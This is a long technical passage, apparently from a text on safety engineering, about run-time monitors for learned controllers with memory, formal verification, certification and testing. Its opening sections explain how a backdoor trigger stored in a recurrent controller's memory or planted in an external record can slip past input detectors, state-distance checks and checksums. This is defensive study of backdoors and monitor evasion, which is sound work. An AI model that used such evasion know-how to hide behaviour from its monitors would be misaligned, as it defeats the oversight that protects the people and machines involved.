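A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a network, through its training data or its weights, and that stays hidden until a chosen input, called the trigger, appears. A memoryless controller can issue the bad command only while the trigger is present, but a recurrent controller can store the trigger and act on it much later.

The one-number latch, $h_{t+1} = \tanh(2h_t + y_t)$, illustrates this. If its memory starts at −0.96, the lower of its two resting values, and it receives a reading of 1 three times in a row, the memory moves to −0.73, then −0.42, then 0.15. Because the memory is now above zero, it climbs to 0.96 when the readings return to zero, and stays there. One or two such readings would have had no lasting effect. If the rest of the network responds to the upper value only when the vehicle next approaches a wall, a test can reveal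 that response only if it includes the three readings and a later approach to a wall.

A detector that scores only the present input is unlikely to help. If a reading of 1 is normal, the detector never raises an alarm. If the trigger is unusual, the detector can notice it for three steps, but later readings look like those of any other approach to a wall. A sliding window only delays the problem until the trigger drops out of the window. Requiring two signals at once, as FIPER does, could make detection worse, because the unusual input comes early and the unusual plan comes late. The monitor should at least keep a record of any strong input alarm until the next memory reset.

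Reading the memory state helps, but a stored trigger can be small compared with the rest of the memory. Suppose a memory has 1,000 numbers that vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5. A typical state lies about 15.8 from the average. Moving one number by 1.92, the distance between the latch's two resting values, increases that distance to about 15.9, which is well within the normal variation. If that number normally hardly moves, the Mahalanobis distance would show the change, but an attacker could spread the information over many numbers that do vary. A checksum would miss this attack because it detects bits flipped in the stored state, and here the network computes the state correctly from its inputs.

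The monitor can also run a second copy of the controller and regularly rebuild that copy's memory from a recent log. If the trigger came before the log began, the copy's memory doesn't contain it. The two controllers' outputs then differ when the hidden behaviour begins, and their memory states may differ earlier. A legitimate long-term memory causes the same difference, since the copy also loses information such as which bin the cube came from. The test therefore works best if the designer stores such facts in separate, explicit variables and gives them to both controllers.

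A check on successive plans could also miss smooth hostile behaviour, because a controller that has switched to a different goal may pursue it consistently. Separately trained controllers would be more likely to disagree with the compromised one, provided they didn't learn from the same poisoned data.

The failures in the robot studies came from poor skills and altered conditions, not from attackers. A 92% detection rate for such failures is weak evidence that the detector would catch attacks, because an attacker who knows how it works can look for a trigger that it misses.

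### False entries in an external memory

If a controller looks up records in an external store, an attacker may be able to use a false record to change its commands without altering the network's weights.

False records can arise by accident too. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. If the robot stores "cup grasped" because the gripper closed, later steps may rely on a grasp that never happened. An attacker could also create a false record by showing a camera a misleading scene once. When the controller retrieves the record an hour later, the current images may look normal, so an input detector would find nothing wrong.

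However, an external store is easier to inspect than a vector of activations. Each record can carry its time, its source and a digital signature. The signature shows that the record came from the robot's own system and that nobody changed it, but not that it is true. For important facts, the monitor can require a second sensor to confirm the record, for example by weighing the cup.

The monitor can also recompute the command with each retrieved record left out in turn, which takes 20 extra calculations for 20 records. If removing one record changes the command completely, the robot should confirm that record before acting on it. The monitor should not delete such records automatically, because many will be correct, like the one that identifies the cube's bin. The test would miss two false records that support each other, because removing either one leaves the command unchanged.

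### What the command check still prevents

A command check doesn't need to recognise the attack, because its guarantee doesn't depend on the controller's memory. As long as the monitor's estimate of the physical state is correct, a triggered controller still can't drive the vehicle into the wall.

The controller can still do anything the safety rule permits. It can deliver the cube to the wrong bin, stop the vehicle in the wrong place, or trigger so many overrides that the machine becomes useless. It can also keep the vehicle as close to the safety limit as possible, where a small error in the brake model matters most.

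The protection also depends on the attacker not reaching the monitor, which is another reason to give the monitor its own sensors. The bounds on sensor error in a safety proof usually cover noise and wear, not errors chosen by an attacker.

After an alarm, the machine should save the memory state and the recent log before any reset, because the reset destroys the evidence. Resetting the controller clears a stored trigger, and deleting a false record corrects the store. Neither step removes a backdoor in the weights, so the same trigger would work again. If an engineer suspects a backdoor, the backup should stay in control until the engineer replaces the network.

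## Specifying the monitor and proving that it meets its specification

A command check can contain even a controller with a backdoor, but only if the check is correct. To build the check, engineers name the hazard, write a rule that prevents it, list what the rule assumes, and work out how long the machine takes to react. They then write or generate the code, prove that it follows the rule, and protect the code from the controller it supervises.

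### From hazard to rule

A hazard is a condition that can lead to an accident. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) gives the example of an aircraft that steers itself along a runway using a camera and a neural network. The accident is running off the side of the runway, and the hazard is exceeding the permitted distance from the centreline. Possible causes include a controller that steers away from the line for no reason, and markings that aren't visible to the camera. The second cause affects the choice of monitor, because one that relies on the same markings would fail along with the network. Finding less obvious hazards may require systems-theoretic process analysis, which identifies commands that would be unsafe in some context. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) applies it to a learned controller that already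 has a monitor.

The limit in the rule should be based on the hazard, not on what the controller can achieve. He, Schumann and Yu, in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, simulated a similar taxiing system with several limits on the distance from the centreline. Almost every run broke the 30-foot limit, about half broke the 40-foot limit, and every run passed when the limit was large enough. An engineer who chose the limit from these results alone would be basing it on the network's performance instead of the width of the runway.

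For the vehicle, the hazard is being too close to the wall to stop. In plain words, the monitor's requirement is: "If the vehicle might not be able to stop before the wall when braking waits until the next check, command full braking now." This relies on four assumptions:

- Plant: the vehicle never accelerates faster than 2 m/s², and its brakes deliver at least 5 m/s² once they are fully on.
- Sensors: the range finder is accurate to ±0.5 m and the speedometer is exact.
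- Backup: full braking is safe, so nothing follows too closely behind.
- Timing: at most 0.3 s pass between the last reading that the monitor accepted and full braking.

### Adding up the delays

The 0.3 s is a sum of worst cases. The figures here are invented but plausible:

| Delay | Longest time | Distance at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the next reading | 0.10 s | 1.0 m |
| Sensing, until the reading reaches the monitor | 0.04 s | 0.4 m |
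| Computing and sending the command | 0.01 s | 0.1 m |
| Actuation, until the brakes reach full force | 0.15 s | 1.5 m |
| Total | 0.30 s | 3.0 m |

The 3.0 m is the distance covered at a steady speed, but the controller may be accelerating the vehicle at 2 m/s² until the brakes act. The vehicle then covers 3.09 m before braking and reaches 10.6 m/s, from which it needs 11.24 m to stop instead of 10 m. The delays therefore raise the safe distance from 10 m to 14.33 m.

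The wait for the next reading is easy to forget because it isn't a property of any component. The monitoring tool that He and colleagues use typically runs either once or ten times a second. At 10 m/s, the wait can add as much as 10 m of travel at the slower rate and 1 m at the faster one.

### The requirement as a formula and as a check

With $r$ for the range reading and $v$ for the speed, the requirement becomes

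$$\square\Big(r - 0.5 \;\le\; 0.3v + 0.09 + \frac{(v+0.6)^2}{10} \;\rightarrow\; \text{brake}\Big)$$

The first two terms on the right are the distance covered during the delays, and the third is the stopping distance afterwards. At 10 m/s, the monitor must brake once the reading is 14.83 m or less. As a program, the check takes three lines:

```
need = 0.3*v + 0.09 + (v + 0.6)**2 / 10
accept = (r - 0.5 > need)
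if not accept: brake()
```

The form of the second line matters because a faulty sensor may return the special value "not a number", and any size comparison with that value is false. The program then rejects the reading and brakes. If the line were instead "if `r - 0.5 <= need`, brake", the vehicle would drive on after such a reading. The two versions are equivalent for ordinary real numbers, so a proof that treats $r$ and $v$ as real numbers would not reveal the difference.

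### Proving the rule for any controller

Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, used a theorem prover to check a general proof for Simplex. They write $M$ for the condition that the monitor tests at least every $\tau$ seconds, and $G$ for a condition under which the backup can take over. The whole system stays safe if an engineer can prove three things:

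1. At the start, the system is safe and either $M$ or $G$ holds.
2. From a safe state in which the monitor has just confirmed $M$, the untrusted controller can run for up to $\tau$ seconds without breaking the safety rule, and at the end either $M$ or $G$ holds.
3. From any state in which $G$ holds, the backup keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

For the vehicle, $M$ is the check above and $G$ means that braking now stops the vehicle in time. The proof assumes nothing about the untrusted controller except physical limits such as a top speed, so it holds whether or not the controller has memory.

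One of their examples is a drone that meets another head-on and has to sidestep. The monitor must act while the distance between them is still more than

$$D + 2V_{\max}\Big(\tau + \sqrt{2D/A}\Big)$$

where $D$ is the required separation, $V_{\max}$ the top speed of each drone and $A$ the sideways acceleration. With $D$ = 50 m, $V_{\max}$ = 20 m/s and $A$ = 4 m/s², the sidestep takes 5 seconds. A check every half second requires 270 m, and every further tenth of a second between checks adds 4 m. In another example, in which one drone follows another, the attempt to prove safety revealed that the rule also needed an upper limit on $\tau$, which the engineers had to add.

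Slagel and colleagues also prove a version with handback, in which the condition for returning control must guarantee that $M$ holds again. They give a further rule for proving that some run under the backup brings the system back to a state where $M$ holds, but the rule doesn't establish that every run does.

### What the tools prove

A proof about the rule doesn't cover the program that implements it. Several tools address parts of this problem, but each leaves something the engineer has to establish another way.

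FRET and Copilot, both from NASA, together turn a written requirement into code. FRET accepts restricted English, such as "whenever margin <= 0 the monitor shall immediately satisfy brake", and translates it into temporal logic. After a further translation, Copilot generates a C program that uses a fixed amount of memory. A companion tool can prove that the C program matches the Copilot specification. None of this shows that 0.3 s is the right delay, or that "margin" is the right quantity to test.

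He and colleagues use R2U2, a tool that evaluates temporal formulas on live signals. It can handle deadlines and past events, and its designers intend it to run without disturbing the system it monitors. Its output shows whether the signals have satisfied the formula, but the engineer is responsible for making sure the formula describes the hazard and for choosing the thresholds. He and colleagues take their thresholds from a statistical analysis of simulated runs.

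In RTLola, a monitor is a set of data streams, each computed from sensor readings or from other streams. Before the machine runs, RTLola can calculate an upper limit on the memory the monitor needs. The limit matters for rules about the past because a monitor that stored every reading would eventually run out of space. However, a monitor that stays within its memory limit may still enforce the wrong rule.

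ModelPlex starts with a physical model that has already been proved safe and derives from it, with a proof, a test that compares each measured state with the previous one. As long as the test succeeds, the model allows each step, so the safety proof applies to the run so far. Suppose the vehicle brakes at exactly 5 m/s² in the model but at 4 m/s² in reality. After 0.1 s of full braking, its speed has dropped by 0.4 m/s instead of 0.5 m/s, so the test fails. The other three tools would miss this error, but ModelPlex would detect it too late if the vehicle had waited until the last moment to brake. The test also relies on accurate sensor readings, and its derivation uses exact arithmetic, which the computer's rounded numbers only approximate.

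### Correct code for the wrong rule

He and colleagues give a formula for the taxiing aircraft's heading error $he$, the angle between the aircraft and the runway:

$$\square\big((|he| > 10^\circ)\;\,U_{[0,9\,\text{s}]}\;\,(|he| \le 8^\circ)\big)$$

The symbol $U$ means "until". According to their description, the formula raises an alarm if a large heading error persists for more than 10 seconds. Under the usual meaning of "until", it does something else. At every moment, the heading error must either be at most 8° or be above 10° and stay there until it drops to 8° or less. An error of 9° satisfies neither, so it raises an alarm at once. An aircraft that turns smoothly back from 11° to 7° would also set off the alarm on the way. This formula is closer to the description:

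$$\square\big(|he| > 10^\circ \rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,9\,\text{s}]}\;|he| \le 8^\circ\big)$$

A monitor that evaluated the first formula correctly would still produce false alarms. Trying the formula on a few sequences with known answers, such as ten seconds at 9°, quickly reveals this flaw in the formula, which testing the monitor against the formula can't reveal.

An error can also enter when someone copies a rule from a proof into a document. In Slagel and colleagues' example of one drone following another, the printed switching distance gets smaller as the time between checks gets longer. With a speed difference of 10 m/s, braking at 5 m/s² and a check every 0.1 s, the follower can close 1 m before the next check and another 10 m while braking, so the gap must exceed the minimum separation by 11 m. The printed formula gives only 9.975 m. This is probably a misprint, and the machine-checked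 version may be correct, but a monitor programmed from the printed formula would act too late. Generating the code from the file that the prover checked avoids the copying.

An error in the plant model is harder to find, because the proof, the rule and the code can be consistent with each other even when the model is wrong. Only measurements of the real machine can show, for example, that its brakes are weaker than in the model.

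### Protecting the monitor from the controller

The controller and monitor often share a computer. A bug in the controller, or an attack on it, could then overwrite the monitor's data or use so much processor time that the monitor acts too late. De Niz (2020), in *Runtime-Assurance for AI*, therefore calls a component trusted only if it is both verified and protected.

In the design he describes, the learned controller runs inside a virtual machine on top of a hypervisor, a small program that controls access to memory and the processor. The hypervisor's memory protection has its own proof, so the controller can't write to the monitor's memory. If the controller's side hasn't produced a command by a set time, a safety task in the hypervisor sends a safe command instead. If the deadline is 100 ms and the safety task takes up to 10 ms, the controller has to finish within 90 ms.

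Timing tests are particularly relevant to controllers with memory, because their computing time may depend on their history. For example, searching an external store could take longer as it fills up, so the tests need to include a full store. If the monitor checks the controller's memory state, it should be able to read that memory, but the controller should have no access to the monitor's memory.

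The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends a similar separation of safety-critical code from other code, partly to save work. Testers can then examine changes to the safety-critical code thoroughly and changes to the rest more lightly. A learned controller belongs with the other code only if the monitor prevents every hazard the controller could cause.

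Cofer (2022), in *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering*, describes building a system directly from a verified model of its architecture, on the seL4 operating-system kernel, with older code confined to virtual machines. This reduces the risk that the deployed system has a connection between components that the proof does not cover.

### The Collins taxiing demonstration

Collins Aerospace worked with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota to combine many of these steps in one demonstration, under a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. The team added run-time assurance to Deep Taxi, a Boeing platform for autonomous aircraft taxiing.

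In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020), the neural network estimates the position of the runway or taxiway centreline from camera images, and the estimate guides the steering. Networks for this task vary a lot in size. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes one with 24 layers that outputs the distance from the centreline and the heading error. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes another with about 100 layers and more than two million parameters.

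Cofer explains why the team didn't rely on verifying the network. The aviation software standard DO-178C requires evidence that a program does nothing unintended. For ordinary software, engineers trace the code to its requirements and check that tests have exercised all of it. Neither method provides that evidence for a network, because no line of its code corresponds to a requirement and a few tests can easily run every line. The team therefore accepted that the network might behave in unintended ways and tried to stop that behavior from affecting safety.

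Three monitors estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline:

| Monitor | Method | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | adds up GPS velocity over time | by preference |
| Computer vision | finds the line from edges and patterns | if GPS is missing or less accurate |
| Inertial | adds up measured acceleration | if the other two are unavailable |

A fourth monitor checks whether the network's input resembles its training data. The result helps determine whether the aircraft can resume after a temporary slowdown or stop.

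A selector picks the position estimate with the highest confidence. A contingency manager then commands "normal", "slow" or "halt", depending on where the aircraft is and where it would stop if it braked. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft stops on the runway less often.

The GPS and inertial monitors have memory because they add up measurements, so their errors accumulate. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² in the measured acceleration puts the inertial position estimate off by 0.5 m after 10 seconds and 2 m after 20 seconds. To limit this drift, the vision monitor resets the GPS monitor's position, and the better of those two estimates initialises the inertial monitor. However, one wrong vision estimate can then spread to the other two monitors.

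The team described the architecture in AADL, a language for modelling components and their connections, and gave the components contracts. A contract specifies a component's assumptions about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. For example, the selector's contract might assume that every available monitor's error bound is correct, and guarantee that the aircraft's true position lies within the bound the selector passes on. A tool called AGREE checks whether the components' guarantees together imply the requirement for the whole system. AGREE can't establish that the GPS monitor's error stays within its bound, because that requires measurements. The team generated the programs for the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, along with proofs that the programs are correct.

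A second tool, Resolute, produced the assurance argument, a structured case that the system is safe. The argument rests on the Simplex architecture, the variety of monitors, the proofs for the selector and the contingency manager, and the choice of responses. Resolute ties the claims to the architecture model, so removing a monitor from the model would make the claim that depends on it fail.

To test the arrangement, the team deliberately trained the network badly. One version learned only from morning images and then guided the aircraft at 16:00, when the light was different. With run-time assurance on, the monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Another version learned only from afternoon images and ran at noon. The monitor intervened again, issuing slow or halt commands based on the predicted distance from the centreline.

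Cofer reports no rates of missed hazards or false alarms, so the demonstration shows that the parts can work together but not how reliably. The fault was fairly easy for these monitors because the time of day doesn't affect GPS. A harder test would combine hidden runway markings with a loss of GPS, leaving only the inertial monitor, whose error grows over time. The fault also came from the lighting rather than from a controller's memory.

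In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) searched automatically for conditions that made an aircraft using an experimental Boeing taxiing network leave the centreline, or even the runway. They then used what they found to retrain the network. This eliminated several kinds of failure and improved overall performance, but such a search can't show that no others remain.

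Cofer asks whether engineers can always define a monitor and a backup that are simpler to verify than the network. They could for taxiing, where a GPS position and a stop command provide much of what the monitor and backup need. Whether they could for a task such as folding a towel is less clear, because nobody has a short rule for identifying a bad outcome.

### What approval bodies ask for

The standard closest to this subject is ASTM F3269, on bounding the behaviour of unmanned aircraft that contain "complex functions", a category that includes learned controllers. The Collins team followed the 2017 edition, which ASTM revised in 2021 as F3269-21. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes these two editions as the first certification recommendations for run-time assurance, and run-time assurance as the most likely near-term route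 to certifying advanced controllers. Cofer says the aim is a standard that the US Federal Aviation Administration would accept as sufficient, so that developers could keep changing the complex function without recertifying the whole vehicle.

European regulators have concentrated more on the learning itself. The machine-learning guidance of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) lists objectives for intended use, safety assessment, data, training and the reduction of remaining risks. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) shows how statistical analysis and run-time monitoring can support some of these objectives for a taxiing aircraft. *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* (Warwick) reports that Boeing has since demonstrated automated taxiing on a Cessna Caravan in a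 joint project with EASA to work out what the rules should be.

SAE and EUROCAE, which write industry standards for aviation, have been developing a joint process under the numbers ARP6983 and ED-324. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, outlines the draft of that time, then called AS6983:

1. Define the operating conditions, collect data that represent them, and train the model.
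2. Verify the trained model, including the absence of unintended behaviour.
3. Implement the model as conventional software.
4. Show on the target computer that the implementation keeps the properties of the trained model.

The second step covers generalization to inputs between the training examples, stability under small disturbances to an input, and robustness to inputs near the edge of the permitted conditions. EASA's guidance of February 2023 was also a draft for comment, so an applicant should work from the latest edition of each document.

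Cofer suggests starting with functions whose failure has minor effects, or with networks that have only a few numerical inputs, each with a known range. He expects complex vision networks to remain a problem when they need the highest level of assurance.

The US Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook offers military test teams non-binding advice. In it, the department recommends run-time assurance, using a deterministic wrapper around the system, partly because this lets testers explore risky behaviour without losing the vehicle. The drawbacks it lists are that engineers have to define a safety boundary in many dimensions and check it in real time, and that the wrapper itself needs verification. To organise the evidence, the department recommends an assurance case, which links claims to evidence and records possible objections and the answers to them.

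### Frozen weights and the definition of learning

These documents generally treat a system that has finished learning differently from one that learns in use. The Department of Defense uses the term "dynamic learning" for systems that can modify their algorithm while deployed, and warns that test results describe such systems only at the time of testing. De Niz similarly lists methods for verifying trained networks in advance and proposes a run-time enforcer for evolving ones. The SAE and EUROCAE draft implies the same division through the order of its steps, since verifying a trained model is of little use if the model keeps changing afterwards.

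A recurrent controller with fixed weights counts as frozen under the wording of this distinction because nothing modifies its algorithm, but its behaviour can still change. The Department of Defense illustrates dynamic learning with a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and afterwards avoids brown surfaces, including safe ones. A frozen controller could do the same through its memory state, just as the recurrent networks learned to play new bandit problems.

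The robot policy with fast weights would probably count as dynamic learning, because some of its weights change during use. But those weights are part of its memory state, and its update rule is fixed, like the recurrent controller's. A definition based on whether weights change therefore puts the two in different categories, even though a tester faces the same problem with both.

It is more useful to distinguish controllers by how long a change in behaviour can last and what removes it. A recurrent controller that resets before every task loses what it has learned, so tests that run from a reset to the end of the longest task can in principle cover its whole range of experience. A legged robot that keeps its context after a fall, or a vehicle that runs for weeks without a reset, is much closer to a system that learns in use. It makes sense to apply the guidebook's methods for dynamic learning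 to these systems, such as continued testing after deployment, even though their weights never change.

The three properties in the SAE and EUROCAE draft also need a wider definition. Each concerns the response to an input, and for a controller with memory that input has to be a whole sequence. Incremental input-to-state stability, for example, would be a suitable definition of stability. For simple networks, Cofer suggests testing the input range very densely. A dense set of single readings would leave out the effects of memory in the quadrotor policy, which might seem to qualify as simple because it takes numbers instead of images.

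A command check works the same way on either side of the line, but the approval documents would still need to describe the memory wherever the safety case relies on the controller's own behaviour, for instance to show that overrides will be rare. The description should cover what the memory state contains, when it resets and to what values, the longest time between resets, and the forgetting time, and say whether the forgetting time was proved or only measured.

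## Testing the monitor on long sequences

A proof that the monitor follows its rule relies on assumptions about the machine, the sensors and the backup. Tests over whole missions, each running from one reset of the controller's memory to the next, can reveal where those assumptions fail. They also show how often the monitor interrupts useful work.

### What to measure

The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes running the same scenarios with and without the monitor, then counting the failures it prevented and its unnecessary interventions. In a simulator, reusing the random seeds gives both runs the same gusts and sensor noise, so they differ only once the monitor intervenes.

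Suppose a tester simulates 1,000 missions of the vehicle both ways (the numbers are invented):

| | Crash with the monitor | No crash with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Crash without the monitor | 2 | 38 |
| No crash without the monitor | 1 | 959 |

The two missions that crash with or without the monitor contain hazards that it missed. In one mission the monitor caused a crash, perhaps by braking in front of a lorry. Any intervention in the 960 missions of the bottom row was a false alarm, because the vehicle would not have crashed without it.

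Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define three measures for this kind of comparison. Give each mission a safety score $S$ and a score $M$ for how much of its task it completed. Averaged over missions,

$$\text{safety gain} = \overline{S_{\text{with}} - S_{\text{without}}}, \qquad \text{residual hazard} = \overline{S_{\text{perfect}} - S_{\text{with}}}$$

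$$\text{availability cost} = \overline{M_{\text{without}} - M_{\text{with}}}$$

where "perfect" means that the learned component makes no errors. If $S$ is 0 for a crash and 1 otherwise, the safety gain is 0.037 and the residual hazard is 0.003. They add up to 0.040, the crash rate without the monitor. If 930 missions reached their destination without the monitor and 880 with it, the availability cost is 0.05.

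Guerin and colleagues designed these measures for networks that interpret sensor data, and each score covers the consequences of a single output. They also assume that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. This assumption fails for a controller with memory, so the scores here cover whole missions.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes monitors that check the intended operating conditions, monitors that look for inputs unlike the training data, and monitors that look for signs of the model failing. A test can easily measure the wrong one of these abilities. A network can cope with some unfamiliar inputs and fail on familiar ones, so a monitor could be excellent at recognising strange images and still miss many hazards.

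Warning time is the time from the alarm to the last moment when handing over to the backup would still work. At a steady 10 m/s, the vehicle needs 10 m to stop, plus 1.6 m for the 0.16 s that the computer and brakes take to respond. An alarm with 13 m left gives a warning time of 0.14 s. An alarm with 11 m left is 0.06 s too late, and the tester should count it as a missed hazard even though it came before the crash. For more complicated machines, the tester can restart the simulation from a series of saved points and find the last one from which the backup succeeds. The average warning time can look adequate even when some alarms are late. For example, nine warning times of 1 s and one of −0.1 s average 0.89 s. A test report should therefore include the shortest warning times and the share that were long enough.

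### Small false-alarm rates over long missions

A false-alarm rate that looks tiny per step can make a machine almost unusable. Suppose the monitor raises a false alarm on 1 step in 10,000, independently at each step, and a mission lasts 6,000 steps, or ten minutes for the vehicle. The share of missions with at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.9999^{6000} \approx 0.45$$

To interrupt only 1% of missions, the monitor would need a rate of about 1 in 600,000 steps.

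Independence between steps is a strong assumption, because a cause of false alarms such as glare usually lasts for more than one step. If the same number of false alarms came in bursts of 20 steps, only about 3% of missions would contain a burst. The false-alarm rate per step doesn't determine how many missions the monitor interrupts, so the tester has to count interrupted missions directly.

### Choosing the sequences

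A good set of tests includes cases with the same current physical state but different histories. If the monitor's command check uses only the physical state, these cases can be tested without simulating the consequences of the commands. The tester holds the physical state fixed, loads many different memory states into the controller, and submits the same list of commands to the monitor for each one. The monitor must admit the same commands every time. Any difference means that the controller's memory is affecting the check, perhaps through a state estimate shared by the controller and the monitor.

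If the monitor has its own memory, its answers should differ when the rule allows an action after one history but not after another. For instance, the drug pump's monitor must reject waiting if a blood reading is due now and allow it if none is due.

Loading memory states by hand can create combinations that never occur in use. To test the complete system, it is better to drive the vehicle along several routes that all end 20 m from the wall at 10 m/s, then continue each run in the same way.

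Test runs have to last longer than the forgetting time, and long enough for every store to fill up and every timer to expire. If an external store holds 10,000 records and gains one per second, it fills up after about 2 hours and 47 minutes. Shorter tests never exercise the rule that decides which records to delete.

Overrides and returns need to vary in length too. The speed controller that adds up past errors exceeds the vehicle's acceleration limit only after overrides of 14 steps or more, so testing only shorter ones would miss the problem. Two overrides in quick succession are also worth testing, because the second can begin before the controller's memory has recovered from the first.

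Testers should also deliberately damage the stored memory. In the usual 32-bit floating-point format, flipping the lowest bit of 0.5 changes it by about 0.00000006, while flipping the highest bit of its exponent turns it into roughly $1.7 \times 10^{38}$. Flipping that same exponent bit in 1.5 produces "not a number", which some comparisons in a monitor handle badly. The quadrotor policy's memory has 512 bits, so flipping each one at 20 different moments takes 10,240 runs.

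Random damage to the memory is often easy to detect, because a simple range check can catch a huge number. A harder test replaces the memory with an ordinary state from ten minutes earlier or from another vehicle. Tests should damage the monitor's memory separately from the controller's, because only damage to the monitor's memory should make the command check more cautious.

### Coverage of memory states

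In ordinary software testing, coverage measures how much of the program the tests have run. Researchers have tried to define something similar for neural networks, including recurrent ones. *DeepCruiser* (2018) simplifies a recurrent network's memory into a limited number of abstract states, then measures how many of those states, and of the transitions between them, the tests have visited. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, describes a related method, DeepStellar. It also separates states that occurred during training from states that didn't, so a tester can see whether the tests reached unusual memory states.

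The one-number latch shows what this measures. Divide its range from −1 to 1 into four equal intervals. While the latch stays at its lower resting value of −0.96, the tests cover one interval out of four. Three readings of 1 followed by zeros take the memory through all four, which gives 100% state coverage. But the run includes only 6 of the 16 possible transitions, and none back to the lower value. (Some of the 16 may be impossible, so 100% may not be reachable.)

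Tests can cover every state and transition and still miss a backdoor like the latch's, because they may never combine the upper memory value with an approach to a wall. A tester could instead count the pairs of memory region and physical situation that the tests cover, but the number of possible pairs grows quickly.

Other measures are based on the network's internal components. *testRNN* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) combines three coverage measures for LSTM networks with a generator that repeatedly alters existing test inputs. In the later version described by Guo and colleagues, the measures record whether values inside the network exceed their training thresholds, whether they change sharply between steps, and whether they follow the patterns the network learned over time. *DeepCover* (Golshanrad and Faghih, 2024) instead clusters similar memory states, so the regions follow the data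 rather than a fixed grid.

Most of the evidence suggests that high coverage is not a reliable way to find failures. In one study that Guo and colleagues review, coverage based on neuron outputs did not correlate significantly with error rates on natural inputs. High-coverage tests had seemed effective mainly because their generators were designed to produce misleading inputs. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) also concludes that coverage is a poor indicator of fault detection.

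There are exceptions. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) proposes a measure that treats each layer as a whole, and reports that it correlates substantially with a test set's ability to reveal defects. Golshanrad and Faghih report a statistical relationship between their measures and the error rate of recurrent networks. However, their networks classified handwritten digits and short spoken commands, so, unlike a controller's errors, the networks' errors didn't affect the next input.

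For now, coverage is more useful for finding gaps than for supporting a safety claim. If no test reached the upper half of the latch's range, the tester knows what to try next. But a tester can infer very little from 95% coverage about how often the machine will fail.

### Falsification

Falsification searches directly for a sequence that breaks the rule. The tester defines a margin that is positive while the system obeys the rule and negative once the system breaks it. For the vehicle, the margin could be the smallest distance to the wall during the run. An optimiser then changes the gusts, sensor errors and target speeds to make the margin as small as possible.

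The tester keeps the monitor switched on during the search, so any failure found is one that can happen even with the monitor running. A separate search can look for false alarms by favouring runs in which the monitor intervenes even though the vehicle would have stayed far from the wall without it.

*Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (2024) describes falsification as effective for complex control systems but sometimes impractically slow when the controller is a neural network. It proposes searching with a proxy, a program that behaves similarly to the controller but takes less computation to run. For a controller with memory, the proxy would also have to reproduce the effects of earlier inputs, and the tester would still have to confirm each failure on the real controller.

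The paper also finds that falsification covers combined rules poorly. This can happen when the optimiser minimises the smallest of several margins. If one margin is usually about 0.5 m and another about 20°, the search may reduce almost only the first, because 0.5 is the smaller number. Scaling the margins or searching for each violation separately reduces the problem.

### Adaptive stress testing

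Some failures are possible but so unlikely that they matter little. Another car can always swerve into the vehicle's path at the last moment. Adaptive stress testing, as Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, present it, therefore looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. With $x_t$ for the disturbance at step $t$ and $s_t$ for the state of the simulation, it tries to maximise

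$$\prod_t p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to the run ending in a failure.}$$

A reinforcement-learning program chooses the disturbances. It receives a reward of $\log p(x_t \mid s_t)$ at each step, plus a large reward at the end if there is a failure. If there is no failure, the final reward is replaced by a penalty equal to the miss distance, which guides the search towards near misses.

Suppose the disturbances are independent, normally distributed gusts. One failing run contains ten gusts of one standard deviation each, and another contains a single gust of five standard deviations and nine calm steps. The first run's log-probability is higher by $(25 - 10)/2 = 7.5$, so it is about 1,800 times as likely. The method can therefore find failures that build up from small, persistent disturbances, which may happen when the controller's memory adds up errors.

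Lee and colleagues designed one version for simulators with hidden memory. The aircraft collision-avoidance software they tested came as a compiled program that kept information between calls and gave them no access to it. Their solution uses the fact that a simulation repeats exactly if it receives the same random seeds. A list of seeds can then stand for the entire hidden state, including the memory of the controller and the monitor. The search works as follows:

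1. Reset the simulator to its fixed starting state, with an empty list of seeds.
2. At the current list, add a new random seed if there have been fewer than $kN^\alpha$ so far, where $N$ is the number of earlier visits. Otherwise, choose the known seed with the best combination of high average reward and few previous trials.
3. Advance the simulator one step with that seed, and record the probability of the disturbance, whether a failure occurred, and the miss distance at the end of the run.
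4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is one the search has never reached. Store it, and finish the run with random seeds.
5. Use the total reward to update the average for every stored choice along the way. If this run has the highest total so far, save its complete list of seeds.
6. Start again from step 1 until the computing budget runs out, then replay the best list to reproduce the failure.

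With $k = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, for example, the search tries up to about ten different seeds after 100 visits to the same point. This limit makes it return to promising beginnings instead of always trying a new seed.

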